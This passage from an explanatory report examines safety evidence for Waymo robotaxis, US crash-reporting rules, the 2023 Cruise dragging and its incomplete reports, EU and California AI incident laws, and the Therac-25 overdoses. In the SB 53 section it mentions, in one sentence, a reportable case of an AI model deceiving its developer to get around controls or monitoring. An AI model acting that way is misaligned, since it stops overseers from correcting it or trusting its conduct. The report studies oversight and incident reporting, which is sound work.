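The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US car insurers fund, did its own comparison in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint awaiting peer review. It used the crash reports that companies must file with NHTSA. Because these include many scrapes that no ordinary driver would report, the researchers read the descriptions of 736 crashes involving driverless or supervised test cars and judged whether each would have led a reasonable person to call the police. They answered yes or maybe for 22%. Of those crashes, 64 involved driverless Waymo cars, which drove about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024.

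| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Humans, per million miles | Ratio, with 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 0.32 (0.25 to 0.40) |
| Non-fatal injury | 14 | 0.28 | 1.49 | 0.19 (0.11 to 0.32) |
| Hit from behind, two vehicles | 13 | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.60 (0.35 to 1.03) |
| Involving a cyclist | 3 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 1.19 (0.38 to 3.69) |
| Fatal | 0 | 0 | 0.02 | too few to say |

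A ratio of 0.19 means 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers had, almost the same as Waymo's own 82%. But Waymo puts its injury rate at 0.67 per million miles and the human rate at 3.77, both more than twice the IIHS figures. Waymo includes minor injuries that the IIHS researchers left out, and corrects the human figure for unreported crashes. The two methods therefore have different weaknesses, so their close agreement makes the result more convincing than either study alone.

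The cyclist row has only three crashes, which is too few to show whether Waymo does better than human drivers. The count is compatible with anything from 62% below the human rate to more than three times that rate. After more miles, Waymo reports nine injury crashes involving cyclists, where it would expect about 65 from human drivers.

Teoh and colleagues acknowledge that the IIHS judgments about what a reasonable person would report are subjective. They checked the judgments against records of police involvement, which they found in 16% of the crashes judged unreportable and 68% of those judged reportable. They also depended on Waymo for the mileage, since no US rule requires operators to publish it. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) needs no mileage because it compares the mix of crash types instead of crash rates. Its results agree in direction with Waymo's reductions in intersection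 and single-vehicle crashes, but a mix of crash types can't show how often a fleet crashes.

Some of the Waymo cars that crashed had no passengers to injure, which explains part of the reduction in injuries but not most of it. Of the 64 cars, 31 were empty. Six of their crashes caused an injury or had an unknown outcome, compared with 15 of the 33 crashes with occupied cars. If the empty cars' crashes had been as harmful as the others, the total would have been about 29 instead of 21, still well below the 84 expected at the human rate. Waymo adds that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and that airbag crashes have fallen by a similar amount.

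The average human crash rate includes crashes by people who drive drunk, distracted or aggressively. Beating it shows that replacing typical driving in these cities with Waymo's would prevent injuries, but not that the cars drive as well as a careful, sober person could. Teoh and colleagues say that a lower crash rate than humans' does not make a fleet safe, and they limit their findings to Waymo and the places they studied. Quartz (2026) notes that the cars use only urban roads mapped in advance.

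### What the miles show about deaths

Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in Waymo's 50 million miles. Over the same years and in the same areas, human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes in about 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. This rate excludes motorways, and it is higher than the national death rate partly because it counts every vehicle in a fatal crash. At that rate, 50 million miles would produce an average of 1.1 fatal crashes, with a one in three chance of none. Waymo's record therefore does not show that its cars were less deadly than human drivers. By the rule of three, it is consistent with any rate up to 6 fatal crashes per 100 million miles.

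Waymo's record includes fatal crashes. NBC Bay Area described a collision in San Francisco in January 2025 as the first fatal crash involving a driverless car. Boing Boing (2025) reported that in September 2025 a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, ran into the back of an empty Waymo that was yielding to a pedestrian, and that another vehicle then struck and killed him. *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)* (Alvarez, 2026) describes a third death, in which another vehicle hit a pedestrian and threw them into the path of an empty robotaxi.

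In the last two cases, hardly anyone would blame the Waymo. But human drivers are also involved in fatal crashes that others cause, and the benchmark includes those. Removing such crashes from Waymo's record would require removing them from the human benchmark too, which is rarely possible with police data.

If the San Francisco and Tempe crashes were the only fatal ones through June 2026, Waymo's cars were involved in two fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles. That is about 0.7 per 100 million miles, one-third of the human rate of 2.2 in the IIHS study. But the 95% confidence interval, 0.09 to 2.7, includes the human rate. At that rate, Waymo's cars would have been involved in about six fatal crashes over the same distance, with a 6% chance of two or fewer. This suggests that Waymo's rate is lower, but it misses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, and the benchmark comes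 from slightly different years and cities. Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough to test for a difference in deaths, so it combines them with serious injuries.

The fall in serious injuries is a reason to expect fewer deaths. Speeding and drunkenness cause many fatal crashes, and Waymo designs its cars to obey the speed limit. Waymo also simulated past fatal crashes involving human drivers around Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver.

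These simulations cover the ways human drivers kill people. If the software has a rare, deadly fault of its own, the simulations are unlikely to expose it, and the injury record might not expose it either. It is reasonable to believe that Waymo's cars are less deadly than human drivers, but that belief depends on an argument about causes that the mileage has not yet confirmed.

### What a patch does to the record

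Waymo changed its software and hardware many times over the 271.3 million miles, but the calculations so far have treated that mileage as the record of one system.

In *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), NHTSA reported that the fleet drove about 2 million miles a week. Suppose Waymo released new software every 11 weeks and every car ran the same version. Each version would accumulate 22 million miles. If nobody died in that time, the rule of three would put the upper limit on the death rate at 13.6 per 100 million miles, more than twelve times the national rate of 1.09 that Kalra and Paddock used. At today's 4 million miles a week, the limit would be 6.8. To lower it to 1.09, Waymo would have to leave the software unchanged for about 69 weeks and have no deaths. It would need even longer if it released each version gradually, so that several were running at once.

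Injury crashes happen often enough to judge a single software version. Over 44 million miles, human drivers would have about 166 injury crashes by Waymo's benchmark, and Waymo would have about 29 at its current rate. If a new version made injuries much more common, the increase would show up within weeks.

Waymo pools all versions of its driving system in most of its published comparisons. It explains that splitting the miles by version would weaken the statistics, and that researchers also pool data when they study other safety features, such as automatic emergency braking from several manufacturers. Pooling is reasonable for estimating how many injuries the fleet has prevented so far, but it doesn't isolate the safety of the current version, which is the one passengers rely on today.

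The strictest response is to restart the count after every change that could affect safety. Without that rule, a developer could dismiss each crash by saying it had fixed the cause, while still counting all the safe miles driven by the same faulty software. A record kept this way would improve however badly the cars performed. The developer deserves credit for such a record only if nearly all its diagnoses and corrections were right.

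Restarting the mileage count after a change to the passenger screen seems excessive. If engineers can show that a change affects only one isolated part of the software, the earlier miles should still count for the rest. But small changes can have large effects. In 2015 an Airbus A400M military transport crashed near Seville because the calibration data for its engine software had been corrupted. When engineers retrain a neural network, no part of its behaviour is clearly isolated from the change.

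Partial credit also shrinks with each patch. Suppose an assessor is 95% sure that the original version meets some safety limit and, for each patch, 99% sure that it hasn't pushed the system over that limit. Without new evidence, the assessor's doubt could reach 25% after twenty patches, the original 5% plus 1% for each patch. A developer that patches often therefore has to keep collecting evidence just to maintain the same confidence.

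The old miles can also stay relevant as evidence about Waymo's release process. Waymo says it uses simulations, tests and a structured argument called a safety case to decide whether a version is safe enough to release, then uses the crash record to check whether this process works. If dozens of versions have passed the process and the fleet's injury rate has stayed low, the next version is probably fine too. This seems the best use of the pooled record, because it doesn't assume that the software has stayed the same. The same limit on rare events still applies, though, because a process that approves a version with a lethal fault once in fifty releases could appear to work perfectly for years.

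### Lives saved by early release

As Koopman and Wagner pointed out, waiting for proof leads to avoidable deaths if the cars are safer than human drivers. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND modelled this tradeoff in *The Enemy of Good* (2017). They compared releasing self-driving cars once they were 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. Early release saved more lives over the long run in every scenario, in many cases more than half a million. Waymo cites a RAND model with this result to explain why it doesn't wait for perfect technology.

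Suppose self-driving cars replace human driving that kills 1,000 people a year. They start out 10% safer and improve steadily until they are 90% safer after ten years. Over the decade they save about 5,000 lives, all of which would be lost by waiting. Even if the cars were 10% more dangerous at first and also reached 90% safer in ten years, they would cause about 50 extra deaths in the first year, save about 50 lives in the second, and save many more after that.

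The argument depends far more on the cars improving, which is what deploy-and-patch is supposed to deliver. If they replaced human driving that kills 1,000 people a year and stayed 10% more dangerous, they would cause 100 extra deaths every year. A small fleet would drive too few miles to give much warning. By Kalra and Paddock's formula, confirming even that a car is 10% less deadly than humans takes about 51 billion miles, or well over two hundred years at Waymo's current pace. A fleet large enough to replace that much human driving would cover the distance in seven months, but people would already have died by then.

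RAND also warned in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) that a crash by an immature car could anger the public enough to stop the whole industry. The lives that early release was supposed to save would then be lost.

Even a fleet that injures far fewer people than human drivers do can have a specific fault that is unacceptable. Waymo's cars have driven past stopped school buses, and The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the violations NHTSA is examining came after the software fix. A violation that injures nobody does not raise the injury rate, however close the car came to a child. The people at risk may also differ from those who benefit, since preventing injuries at junctions does not protect children getting off a bus.

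Supporters of early release can argue that taking the cars off the road would send their passengers back to human drivers, who have over five times as many injury crashes per mile. This is a strong argument against shutting the fleet down, but a much weaker one for letting the cars keep driving near school buses while engineers work on the fault, because a company can keep most of the benefit by restricting where and when its cars operate.

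## The US crash-reporting order and the Cruise collision of 2023

A robotaxi company usually learns of a crash before anyone else, because its cars send their data back. Regulators and the public mostly have to rely on what the company tells them. NHTSA's Standing General Order made crash reports compulsory in June 2021, and the IIHS researchers later used these reports to check Waymo's record. In October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi dragged a woman along a San Francisco street, and Cruise left the dragging out of its reports.

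### Who reports, and when

NHTSA served the original order on 108 companies, including carmakers, software developers and ride-hailing firms, according to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021). By May 2026 the list had 106 names. The order covers automated driving systems and Level 2 driver assistance. An automated driving system, such as the one in Waymo's cars, does all the driving under stated conditions. Level 2 driver assistance steers and controls the speed, but a human driver has to watch the road throughout. Private owners and drivers don't have to report anything.

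A company must report a crash if the system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the impact, even if the driver took over at the last moment. This applies even if the company's car touched nothing, for example if it braked oddly and another vehicle swerved into a wall. The reporting period starts when the company hears of the crash from any source, including a news story or an unverified complaint. The deadlines below come from NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025).

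| What the crash involved | Automated driving system | Level 2 driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
| A death, hospital treatment, an airbag, or a strike on a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist | Five days | Five days |
| A vehicle towed away | Five days | No report for this alone |
| Damage above $1,000 | 15th of the next month | No report for this alone |
| Less damage, if the car was the only vehicle involved or struck something | 15th of the next month | No report for this alone |

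A company that reports late, incompletely or untruthfully risks a civil penalty of up to $27,874 a day, capped at about $139 million for a related series of violations.

NHTSA publishes the reports every month as data files that anyone can download. They include the company, the model of car, the month, the type of road, what the car hit and a written account of the crash. Companies may ask NHTSA to keep three items confidential: the version of the automation, whether the car was within the conditions its developer designed it for, and the written account.

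Those are the items an outsider would most want when judging a patch. Outsiders need the version to tell whether a crash happened before or after a correction, and it is hard for them to tell whether two crashes had the same cause without the written account. NHTSA sees the full report either way, and a company has to justify each request.

### What changed in June 2025

The third amendment took effect on 16 June 2025. Until then, companies had one day to report a crash that killed someone, sent someone to hospital or involved a pedestrian or cyclist, and had to file an update within ten days. They now have five days to report, and have to file an update the following month only if they learn something materially new about certain items.

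In its *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*, NHTSA explains that the one-day rule forced companies to keep staff available on weekends and holidays, while the agency's follow-up often didn't start for several days. Companies also tended to call NHTSA directly about the most serious crashes. The longer deadline therefore probably does little harm, provided companies keep making those calls.

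NHTSA also narrowed what companies must report. They previously had to report every crash involving an automated driving system, however slight. Now they can leave out a crash in which another car bumps a stationary robotaxi, if the damage is under $1,000 and none of the more serious outcomes applies. They also no longer have to report a Level 2 crash merely because a vehicle was towed away. When several companies share responsibility for a car, one report is usually enough. NHTSA expects the changes and the companies' growing experience to cut the paperwork from 31,319 hours a year to 19,208.

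Companies no longer have to file a monthly report when they have nothing to disclose, a smaller change that may matter more than it looks. Those reports put on record a company's claim that it had no crashes to report. Without them, a company that had no crashes sends nothing, and so does one that failed to report a crash.

The order has not changed since. In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), published that May, NHTSA decided to keep the current form and asked for approval to collect the reports for another three years. It also plans to turn the order, which otherwise expires in April 2028, into a regulation. In its September 2026 strategy, the US transport department promises to keep overseeing crash reporting but creates no new duties, according to Mondaq's *The Road Ahead For Driverless Vehicles* (2026).

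### What the reports leave out

Sierra Espeland (2026) of NHTSA counted 1,493 separate crashes between July 2021 and June 2025 in which a highly automated driving system was engaged. The agency now expects about 5,425 crash reports a year on automated driving systems, plus 3,704 on Level 2 systems. Growth in the number of robotaxis would explain a large increase, but the reports can't show whether that growth explains all of it, because companies don't have to disclose how many cars they run or how far those cars drive.

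IIHS (2026) asked NHTSA to require companies to report mileage in a standard form. NHTSA refused, saying the order is meant to give early warning of defects, not to compare companies. NHTSA can demand the mileage later if it opens an investigation. This is a reasonable way to decide which crashes to look into, but without the mileage the public cannot calculate a failure rate from the order's data.

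The order also leaves out near misses, although Koopman and Wagner's case for early release relies on learning from them before anyone gets hurt. NHTSA declined to add them because of the extra work for companies. Near misses are also hard to define, since a careful robotaxi routinely brakes for other people's mistakes. The California DMV's *Autonomous vehicle permit holders in California logged more than 9 million test* offers one workable answer. Its list of data for companies to report includes hard braking during tests on faster roads, where the car slows by at least 3 metres per second while braking at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second. That is roughly half the acceleration of gravity, enough to throw a passenger against the seat belt.

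The California list also includes mileage, cars that become stuck, and notices from police officers about traffic violations. Under the federal order, a company does not have to report a robotaxi that runs a red light without crashing. Waymo's violations around stopped school buses came to light without a crash, so investigators had to learn of them from something other than a crash report.

Even the crashes that companies report are hard to compare. On its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* page, NHTSA warns that a manufacturer whose cars transmit detailed data may report more crashes than one that relies on customer complaints. Better monitoring can therefore make a company look more dangerous. The problem is worst with Level 2 systems, because the cars belong to private owners, who may not mention that the system was on. Robotaxi operators own their fleets and usually have detailed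 records of each crash.

Despite these gaps, the order improved on NHTSA's earlier reporting rules. Those rules required only quarterly reports on a limited set of deaths and injuries, generally after someone had alleged a defect, and they didn't identify cars with automated driving. The agency has since used the order's reports in many investigations.

The agency has also declined to require independent verification, which would slow the reports down. Instead, it compares the reports with police records, news stories and complaints, and investigates further when something looks wrong. This can catch a company that hides a whole crash, but it is less likely to catch one that reports the crash and leaves out part of what its car did.

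### How the robotaxi dragged a pedestrian

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a woman crossing a street in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi in the next lane. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then pulled over, dragging her 20 feet (SiliconANGLE, *No intentional deception found in Cruise’s handling of October accident*, 2024). She survived with serious injuries.

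A human driver might also have failed to avoid the first impact, which came moments after the other car hit the pedestrian. But the Cruise car then moved again, whereas a person who had just run into a pedestrian would normally stay put and look for her.

Pulling over makes sense after a minor collision, because a car stopped in a traffic lane can block an ambulance or cause another crash. The robotaxi's software treated this collision as minor. Fortune (2024) reported that the software had classified the impact as a side collision and started to pull over without registering that someone was under the car.

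Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find out why its car had driven on after hitting the woman. According to Carrier Management (2024), Exponent found that the software had misjudged the woman's location, which part of the car had hit her, and the car's own location. Together, these errors led the car to drive on when it should have made an emergency stop. The investigation couldn't establish exactly what Cruise's remote assistance staff had seen that evening, so it remains unclear whether a human could have stepped in.

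In November 2023, Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to change the software that decides how a car responds after a collision. With the patch, a car in a similar situation would stay where it was. Cruise installed it on its supervised test cars and planned to install it on the rest before they drove without a human again. The patch had to be selective, because a car that stopped after every minor collision could block emergency crews, and San Francisco's fire department was already complaining about robotaxis that did so.

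Cruise estimated that, without the patch, a collision with a similar risk of serious injury would occur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. The company had driven about 5 million miles without a human at the wheel. At the estimated rates, it had a 61% to 95% chance of driving that far without such a collision, so its earlier driving couldn't have ruled the fault out.

A few more months of driving also could not have shown that the patch worked. By the rule of three, Cruise would have needed to drive 30 million miles without a similar collision to rule out the higher of its two rates, and 300 million to rule out the lower one. Engineers can check this kind of repair much faster by replaying the crash and simulating many variations of it.

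### What Cruise told regulators

The morning after the crash, Cruise staff met regulators and city officials by video link. They played a recording of the collision but didn't mention the dragging, which Cruise's leaders and more than 100 other employees already knew about. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to review its conduct, found that staff had expected officials to notice the dragging in the recording without being told, and that a poor internet connection probably kept some officials from seeing the whole recording.

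According to the programmer Dan Luu's summary of the law firm's report, the firm's lawyers examined about 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors. They didn't interview the officials or review the safety of the cars. They found no intentional deception. Fortune (2024) reported that they blamed poor leadership, errors of judgment and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators.

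The omission in Cruise's written reports is harder to blame on a bad connection. Its one-day report to NHTSA described the impact but not the dragging. The ten-day report also left out the dragging, so the rush of the first deadline doesn't explain the omission either. In November 2024, Cruise admitted in an agreement with federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation. That admission is hard to reconcile with the law firm's more generous finding.

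The omission was a serious problem for anyone relying on incident reports. Without the dragging, the crash looked like the fault of a human driver, with the robotaxi involved only by bad luck. Cruise would have had no fault to fix, and NHTSA would have had little reason to investigate. The public data would still have included the crash, but not the dragging, which was the failure that mattered.

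California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) learned of the dragging from another government agency and then obtained the full recording. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's permits to operate without a driver. According to Cruise, the DMV's stated reasons included the company's failure to disclose the dragging at the 3 October meeting. Cruise soon stopped driverless operations nationwide.

### How much of the damage came from the report

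Cruise paid three penalties for what it told the authorities or left out, not for the collision itself. California's utilities commission fined it $112,500, after Cruise initially offered $75,000. NHTSA imposed a $1.5 million penalty, and Cruise agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine in its settlement with prosecutors.

NHTSA's settlement also required Cruise to report its mileage and its cars' traffic violations for at least two years. The agency has chosen not to collect this information from other companies.

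The fines totaled about $2.1 million, a small sum for a company in which General Motors had invested billions. The loss of its permits did more harm. Kyle Vogt resigned as chief executive, and the company dismissed nine other executives and then laid off 24% of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). Cruise resumed some driving in other cities in 2024 with humans behind the wheel, but it never reopened its driverless service. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand.

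The crash itself, as well as the cover-up, may have helped destroy Cruise. The DMV suspended the company both because it considered the cars unsafe to operate on public roads and because it found that Cruise had misrepresented information about their safety. Even if Cruise had given a full and immediate account, the DMV might still have suspended it, given how badly the car had injured someone. General Motors might also have given up on the expensive business a year or two later.

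Cruise had a patch for the software fault ready in about five weeks, but no patch could show regulators that the company would be candid about the next crash. Without evidence of that, they had no good reason to accept its assurances about the repair. Cruise had disclosed its March collision with the bus and kept operating, but that crash injured nobody, so it is only weak evidence that candour would have let the company keep operating after the October crash.

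### Aviation's confidential reports

Aviation has a reporting system that starts with individuals. It grew out of a crash in December 1974, when a TWA crew approaching Washington misunderstood their instructions, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's.

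The Aviation Safety Reporting System began in 1976. Since then, pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew have sent it over two million reports of mistakes and near misses. NASA runs the system for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), so people report their errors to an agency that can't take away their licences. Jerome Lederer had called for something similar in 1951, a place where people could confess mistakes without being punished.

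NASA removes names and other identifying details before sharing a report, and the FAA may not use the report to punish the person who filed it. A pilot who reports within ten days can also avoid a fine or suspension for an unintentional violation, even if the FAA learns of it some other way. These protections don't cover accidents or crimes.

NASA's analysts read the reports and may phone the reporter with questions before removing the name, after which the account is hard to check. Reporting is also voluntary, so the number of reports can't be used to calculate a failure rate, and neither can NHTSA's crash counts. The system is good at revealing that a hazard exists, which is often what engineers need to know first.

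A version for robotaxis could collect near misses from remote operators, engineers and test drivers. It wouldn't have shielded a Cruise employee who reported the October collision, because that was an accident. But an employee who had earlier seen a car hit something in a test and then try to pull over could have used it to report this outside the company.

### Serious incidents under the EU AI Act

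Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider, the company that develops a high-risk AI system or sells it under its own name, to report serious incidents. These include deaths, serious harm to someone's health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights. The provider usually has 15 days to report after learning of the incident, but only ten for a death and two for disrupted infrastructure. An organisation that uses the system, such as a hospital or an employer, must tell the provider about a serious incident so that the provider can fix the fault.

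Under the Act, a provider investigating an incident must also inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could obscure the cause. This limits quick repairs, which can destroy evidence as well as remove a fault. NHTSA's order doesn't address that danger.

Most of this is not yet in operation. In July 2026 the EU postponed its rules for high-risk systems until December 2027, and until August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Cars would be largely exempt even then, because the EU regulates them under separate vehicle law.

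A narrower duty already applies. Since August 2025, developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models have had to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. Since August 2026, the Commission has had the power to fine them. It can also demand documents and evaluate a model itself, so it doesn't have to rely on the developer's account of what happened. EU whistleblower law protects employees who report breaches of the Act, but the developer gets no immunity for reporting its own incidents.

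### Critical incidents under California's SB 53

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and covers developers of frontier models, AI models trained with exceptionally large amounts of computing power. These developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

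Most of the incidents on the law's list have already harmed someone. The theft of a model, or a loss of control over one, counts if it leads to death or injury. One category requires no injury. A developer must report a model that deceives the developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. California therefore requires reports of at least one kind of near miss for AI models, while NHTSA has declined to require them for cars.

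Members of the public can report incidents too. The law protects employees who work on these risks if they disclose a serious danger, and the largest developers must give them an anonymous way to raise concerns inside the company. If a similar rule had covered Cruise, any of the 100 or so employees who knew about the dragging might have been able to correct the company's account.

The law is weaker on checking what developers report. The state attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation, but the law gives the Office of Emergency Services no power of its own to inspect a developer's logs. The reports are exempt from California's public records law. From January 2027 the office is to publish an annual summary of anonymised, combined information. This may show that incidents are becoming more common, but outsiders won't be able to use it to check whether a particular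 developer's repairs have worked.

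## The Therac-25 radiation machine and a wrongly identified cause

Even a prompt and complete incident report does little good if the developer repairs the wrong part. That probably happened with the Therac-25, a computer-controlled machine for treating cancer with radiation, which gave six patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. After the second overdose, the manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), blamed a switch, modified the machines and announced an enormous improvement in safety, but four more overdoses followed.

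Leveson and Turner (1993) give the fullest account in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*. They worked from lawsuits, letters and government files, and had little information about how AECL developed its software.

### A machine that relied on software for its safety

An operator positioned the patient, typed in the prescription and started every treatment on the Therac-25, so the machine was not autonomous in today's sense. But software controlled the beam and ran most of the checks that it was safe to fire, which makes the machine an early example of patients' safety depending on software.

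The machine treated shallow tumours with electrons and deeper ones with X-rays. To make X-rays, it fired an electron beam at a target, and a cone-shaped filter evened out and greatly weakened the X-rays that came out. This electron beam was about 100 times stronger than the one used for electron treatment. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path. For electron treatment, this included magnets that spread the beam. In a third position, called field light, a mirror let the operator aim with ordinary light, and the beam was supposed to stay off. The main danger was that the strong beam would come on without the target and filter in place.

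The earlier Therac-20 had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks to guard against this. AECL left many of them out of the Therac-25 and used software checks instead. A single programmer wrote the software over several years, building on code from an older machine. AECL's 1983 safety analysis excluded programming errors because testing had supposedly reduced them. It put the probability of the computer selecting the wrong energy at one in 100 billion, with no justification.

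### The first two overdoses

On 3 June 1985, a 61-year-old woman at the Kennestone centre in Marietta, Georgia, felt a "red-hot sensation" when the beam came on. The hospital's physicist, Tim Still, later estimated that she had received one or two doses of 15,000 to 20,000 rads, a unit of absorbed radiation. A typical treatment dose is about 200 rads. He asked AECL, the manufacturer, whether the machine could deliver an electron beam without spreading it. Three days later its engineers told him it could not, and the company made no changes. The woman lost a breast and the use of one arm.

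The second overdose happened in Hamilton, Ontario, on 26 July. The machine shut down after five seconds, and the console showed the message "H-tilt" and indicated that no dose had been given. The operator pressed P, for "proceed", as operators routinely did after such interruptions. The machine shut down again, and the operator kept pressing P until it would not restart after the fifth attempt. The patient had received an estimated 13,000 to 17,000 rads. She died of her cancer that November. Had she lived, she would have needed a hip replacement because of damage from the overdose.

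The hospital reported the injury, and AECL sent an engineer, but the company could not reproduce the failure. It suspected that one of the three microswitches that reported the turntable's position had briefly failed. When its engineers simulated such a failure, they found two weaknesses. A single bad signal could leave the computer unable to determine the position, and a locking pin could extend while the turntable was well out of place. AECL changed the design so that the computer could still determine the position if any one switch failed, and added a software check on the turntable's movement.

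These were sensible repairs. AECL then told hospitals that its analysis showed an improvement of "at least five orders of magnitude", or 100,000-fold.

A consultant to the Hamilton clinic had recommended a device to measure the turntable's position independently of the computer, and Canada's radiation regulator asked AECL to install one. The device would have guarded against a misplaced turntable whether a switch or the software caused the error, but AECL did not install it at the time. The regulator also wanted dose-rate malfunctions to end the treatment, so that operators could not press P to resume. AECL only reduced the number of permitted restarts from five to three.

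### Why the safety claim did not follow

AECL had never established that the switch caused the overdose. Its quality assurance manager testified that tests of the switch were "inconclusive", and the company told the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that it could not be firm about the exact cause.

In *Medical Devices*, Leveson guesses that the number came from a microswitch's probability of failure, which is typically about one in 100,000. If an accident requires both the switch and another safeguard to fail, and they fail independently, an engineer can multiply the two probabilities, which makes the accident look 100,000 times less likely.

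Even if that calculation were right, it would cover only overdoses caused by switch failures. Suppose switches caused 99 of every 100 overdoses and software caused the other one. Making switch failures 100,000 times rarer would not prevent the software overdose, so overdoses would become only about 100 times rarer. If software caused all of them, the repair would prevent none.

AECL also could not have checked the claim by monitoring the modified machines. If the original machines had given an overdose once in 10,000 treatments, the claimed improvement would have lowered the rate to one in a billion. By the rule of three, the fleet of eleven machines would have had to give three billion treatments without an overdose to confirm that rate with 95% confidence.

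### Yakima and Tyler

Technicians modified the machine in Yakima, Washington, in September 1985. That December, a woman treated there developed parallel red stripes on her hip. The staff looked for an explanation, and even X-rayed her heating pad to see whether its wires matched the stripes. They wrote to AECL in January. The company replied with two pages of reasons why the machine could not have injured her, and made no changes. It also said there had apparently been no similar cases, although it had investigated the Hamilton accident only months earlier. The woman survived after surgery, and the hospital recorded the cause as unknown.

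The hospital dismissed the next failure because it believed AECL's unsupported claim that the machine was now much safer. Its physicist later explained that "we did not believe that there could have been any accelerator malfunction".

On 21 March 1986, an operator in Tyler, Texas, was preparing to treat a man's back with electrons. She typed "x" for X-ray by mistake, moved the cursor up, changed it to "e" and quickly returned to the bottom of the screen. When she turned the beam on, the machine stopped with the message "Malfunction 54". The console showed that it had delivered 6 of 202 units of radiation. She pressed P to proceed. Because the video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken, she could not see or hear that the man was in pain and getting up from the table. Later simulations suggested a dose of 16,500 to 25,000 rads, and he died five months later.

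AECL's engineers spent a day testing the machine without reproducing the malfunction. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, said the company told him it knew of no other overdoses. Its engineers suggested the man had received an electric shock, but an independent engineering firm found no electrical fault. AECL had found nothing to change, and the hospital resumed treatments on 7 April.

Four days later, the same operator made the same correction while preparing to treat another man for skin cancer on his face. The machine displayed "Malfunction 54" again, and the patient died within three weeks.

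### How Fritz Hager reproduced the failure

Hager took the machine out of service and told AECL about the second overdose. The operator remembered exactly what she had done, so she and Hager repeated it until the message came back. Leveson and Turner describe how the pair discovered that it appeared only when someone edited the prescription quickly. Hager had to practise before he could type fast enough to trigger it at will.

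Hager then measured the dose. His first reading was about 804 rads, but he realised that the radiation had overwhelmed the detector. After adjusting his equipment, he measured over 4,000 rads. AECL's engineer still could not reproduce the failure until Hager explained how fast to type. The company then measured 25,000 rads on its own machine.

AECL reported the accidents to the FDA and sent hospitals a letter telling them, as a temporary measure, to remove the cap from the cursor-up key and tape over its contacts. The FDA objected that the letter described neither the defect nor the danger, and made AECL notify the hospitals again.

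### The timing fault

Several software routines ran at the same time. The keyboard routine marked the prescription as complete once the cursor reached the bottom of the screen, even if the operator then moved it back up to change something. A second routine read the beam type, chose the settings for it and adjusted a series of magnets, which took about eight seconds. A third routine read the beam type separately and positioned the turntable.

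The magnet routine was supposed to check for edits throughout those eight seconds. It paused after setting each magnet, and checked for edits only while a marker showed that the magnets were still being set. But the software cleared the marker at the end of the first pause instead of after the last magnet, so it missed any later edit. If an operator changed X-ray to electron after the first pause and returned to the bottom of the screen before the eight seconds were up, the turntable moved to the electron position while the beam kept its X-ray settings. The screen showed the corrected prescription. The intense beam overwhelmed the dose detectors, which then gave a low reading.

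The fault occurred only if the operator chose the wrong beam, noticed late and corrected it within seconds. The Tyler operator was fast enough because she had done the job for some time. The hospital had treated more than 500 patients in the two years before the first accident, but few of those treatments can have included such a correction. The number of patients greatly overstates how often the fault could have occurred.

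### The counter that rolled over to zero

The sixth overdose happened at Yakima on 17 January 1987. The operator had put the turntable in the field-light position to check the patient's alignment, then used the "set" command to return it to the treatment position. The beam came on, but the console showed no dose. After five or six seconds the machine paused, and the operator pressed P. The patient's prescribed dose was 86 rads, but he may have received 8,000 to 10,000. He died in April from complications related to the overdose, though he already had terminal cancer.

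AECL spent a week checking the hardware before it examined the software and found a second fault. A set-up routine ran several hundred times while the machine was getting ready for a treatment. Each pass added one to a stored number, and the software checked the turntable's position only if that number was not zero. The number occupied a single byte, which can hold values only up to 255, so on every 256th pass it returned to zero and the software skipped the check.

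An overdose occurred only if the operator gave the "set" command at exactly that moment, while the turntable was still in the field-light position. The beam then came on at full energy with neither the target nor the spreading magnets in place. To correct the fault, AECL changed the software to store a fixed number instead of counting.

Ed Miller of the FDA thought this fault had probably caused the Hamilton overdose too. Leveson and Turner also consider software a more likely cause than the switch, because the machine's behaviour and the injuries were so similar. But nobody can now determine which fault injured the patients at Kennestone, at Hamilton or in the first Yakima accident.

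### Why the cause was so hard to find

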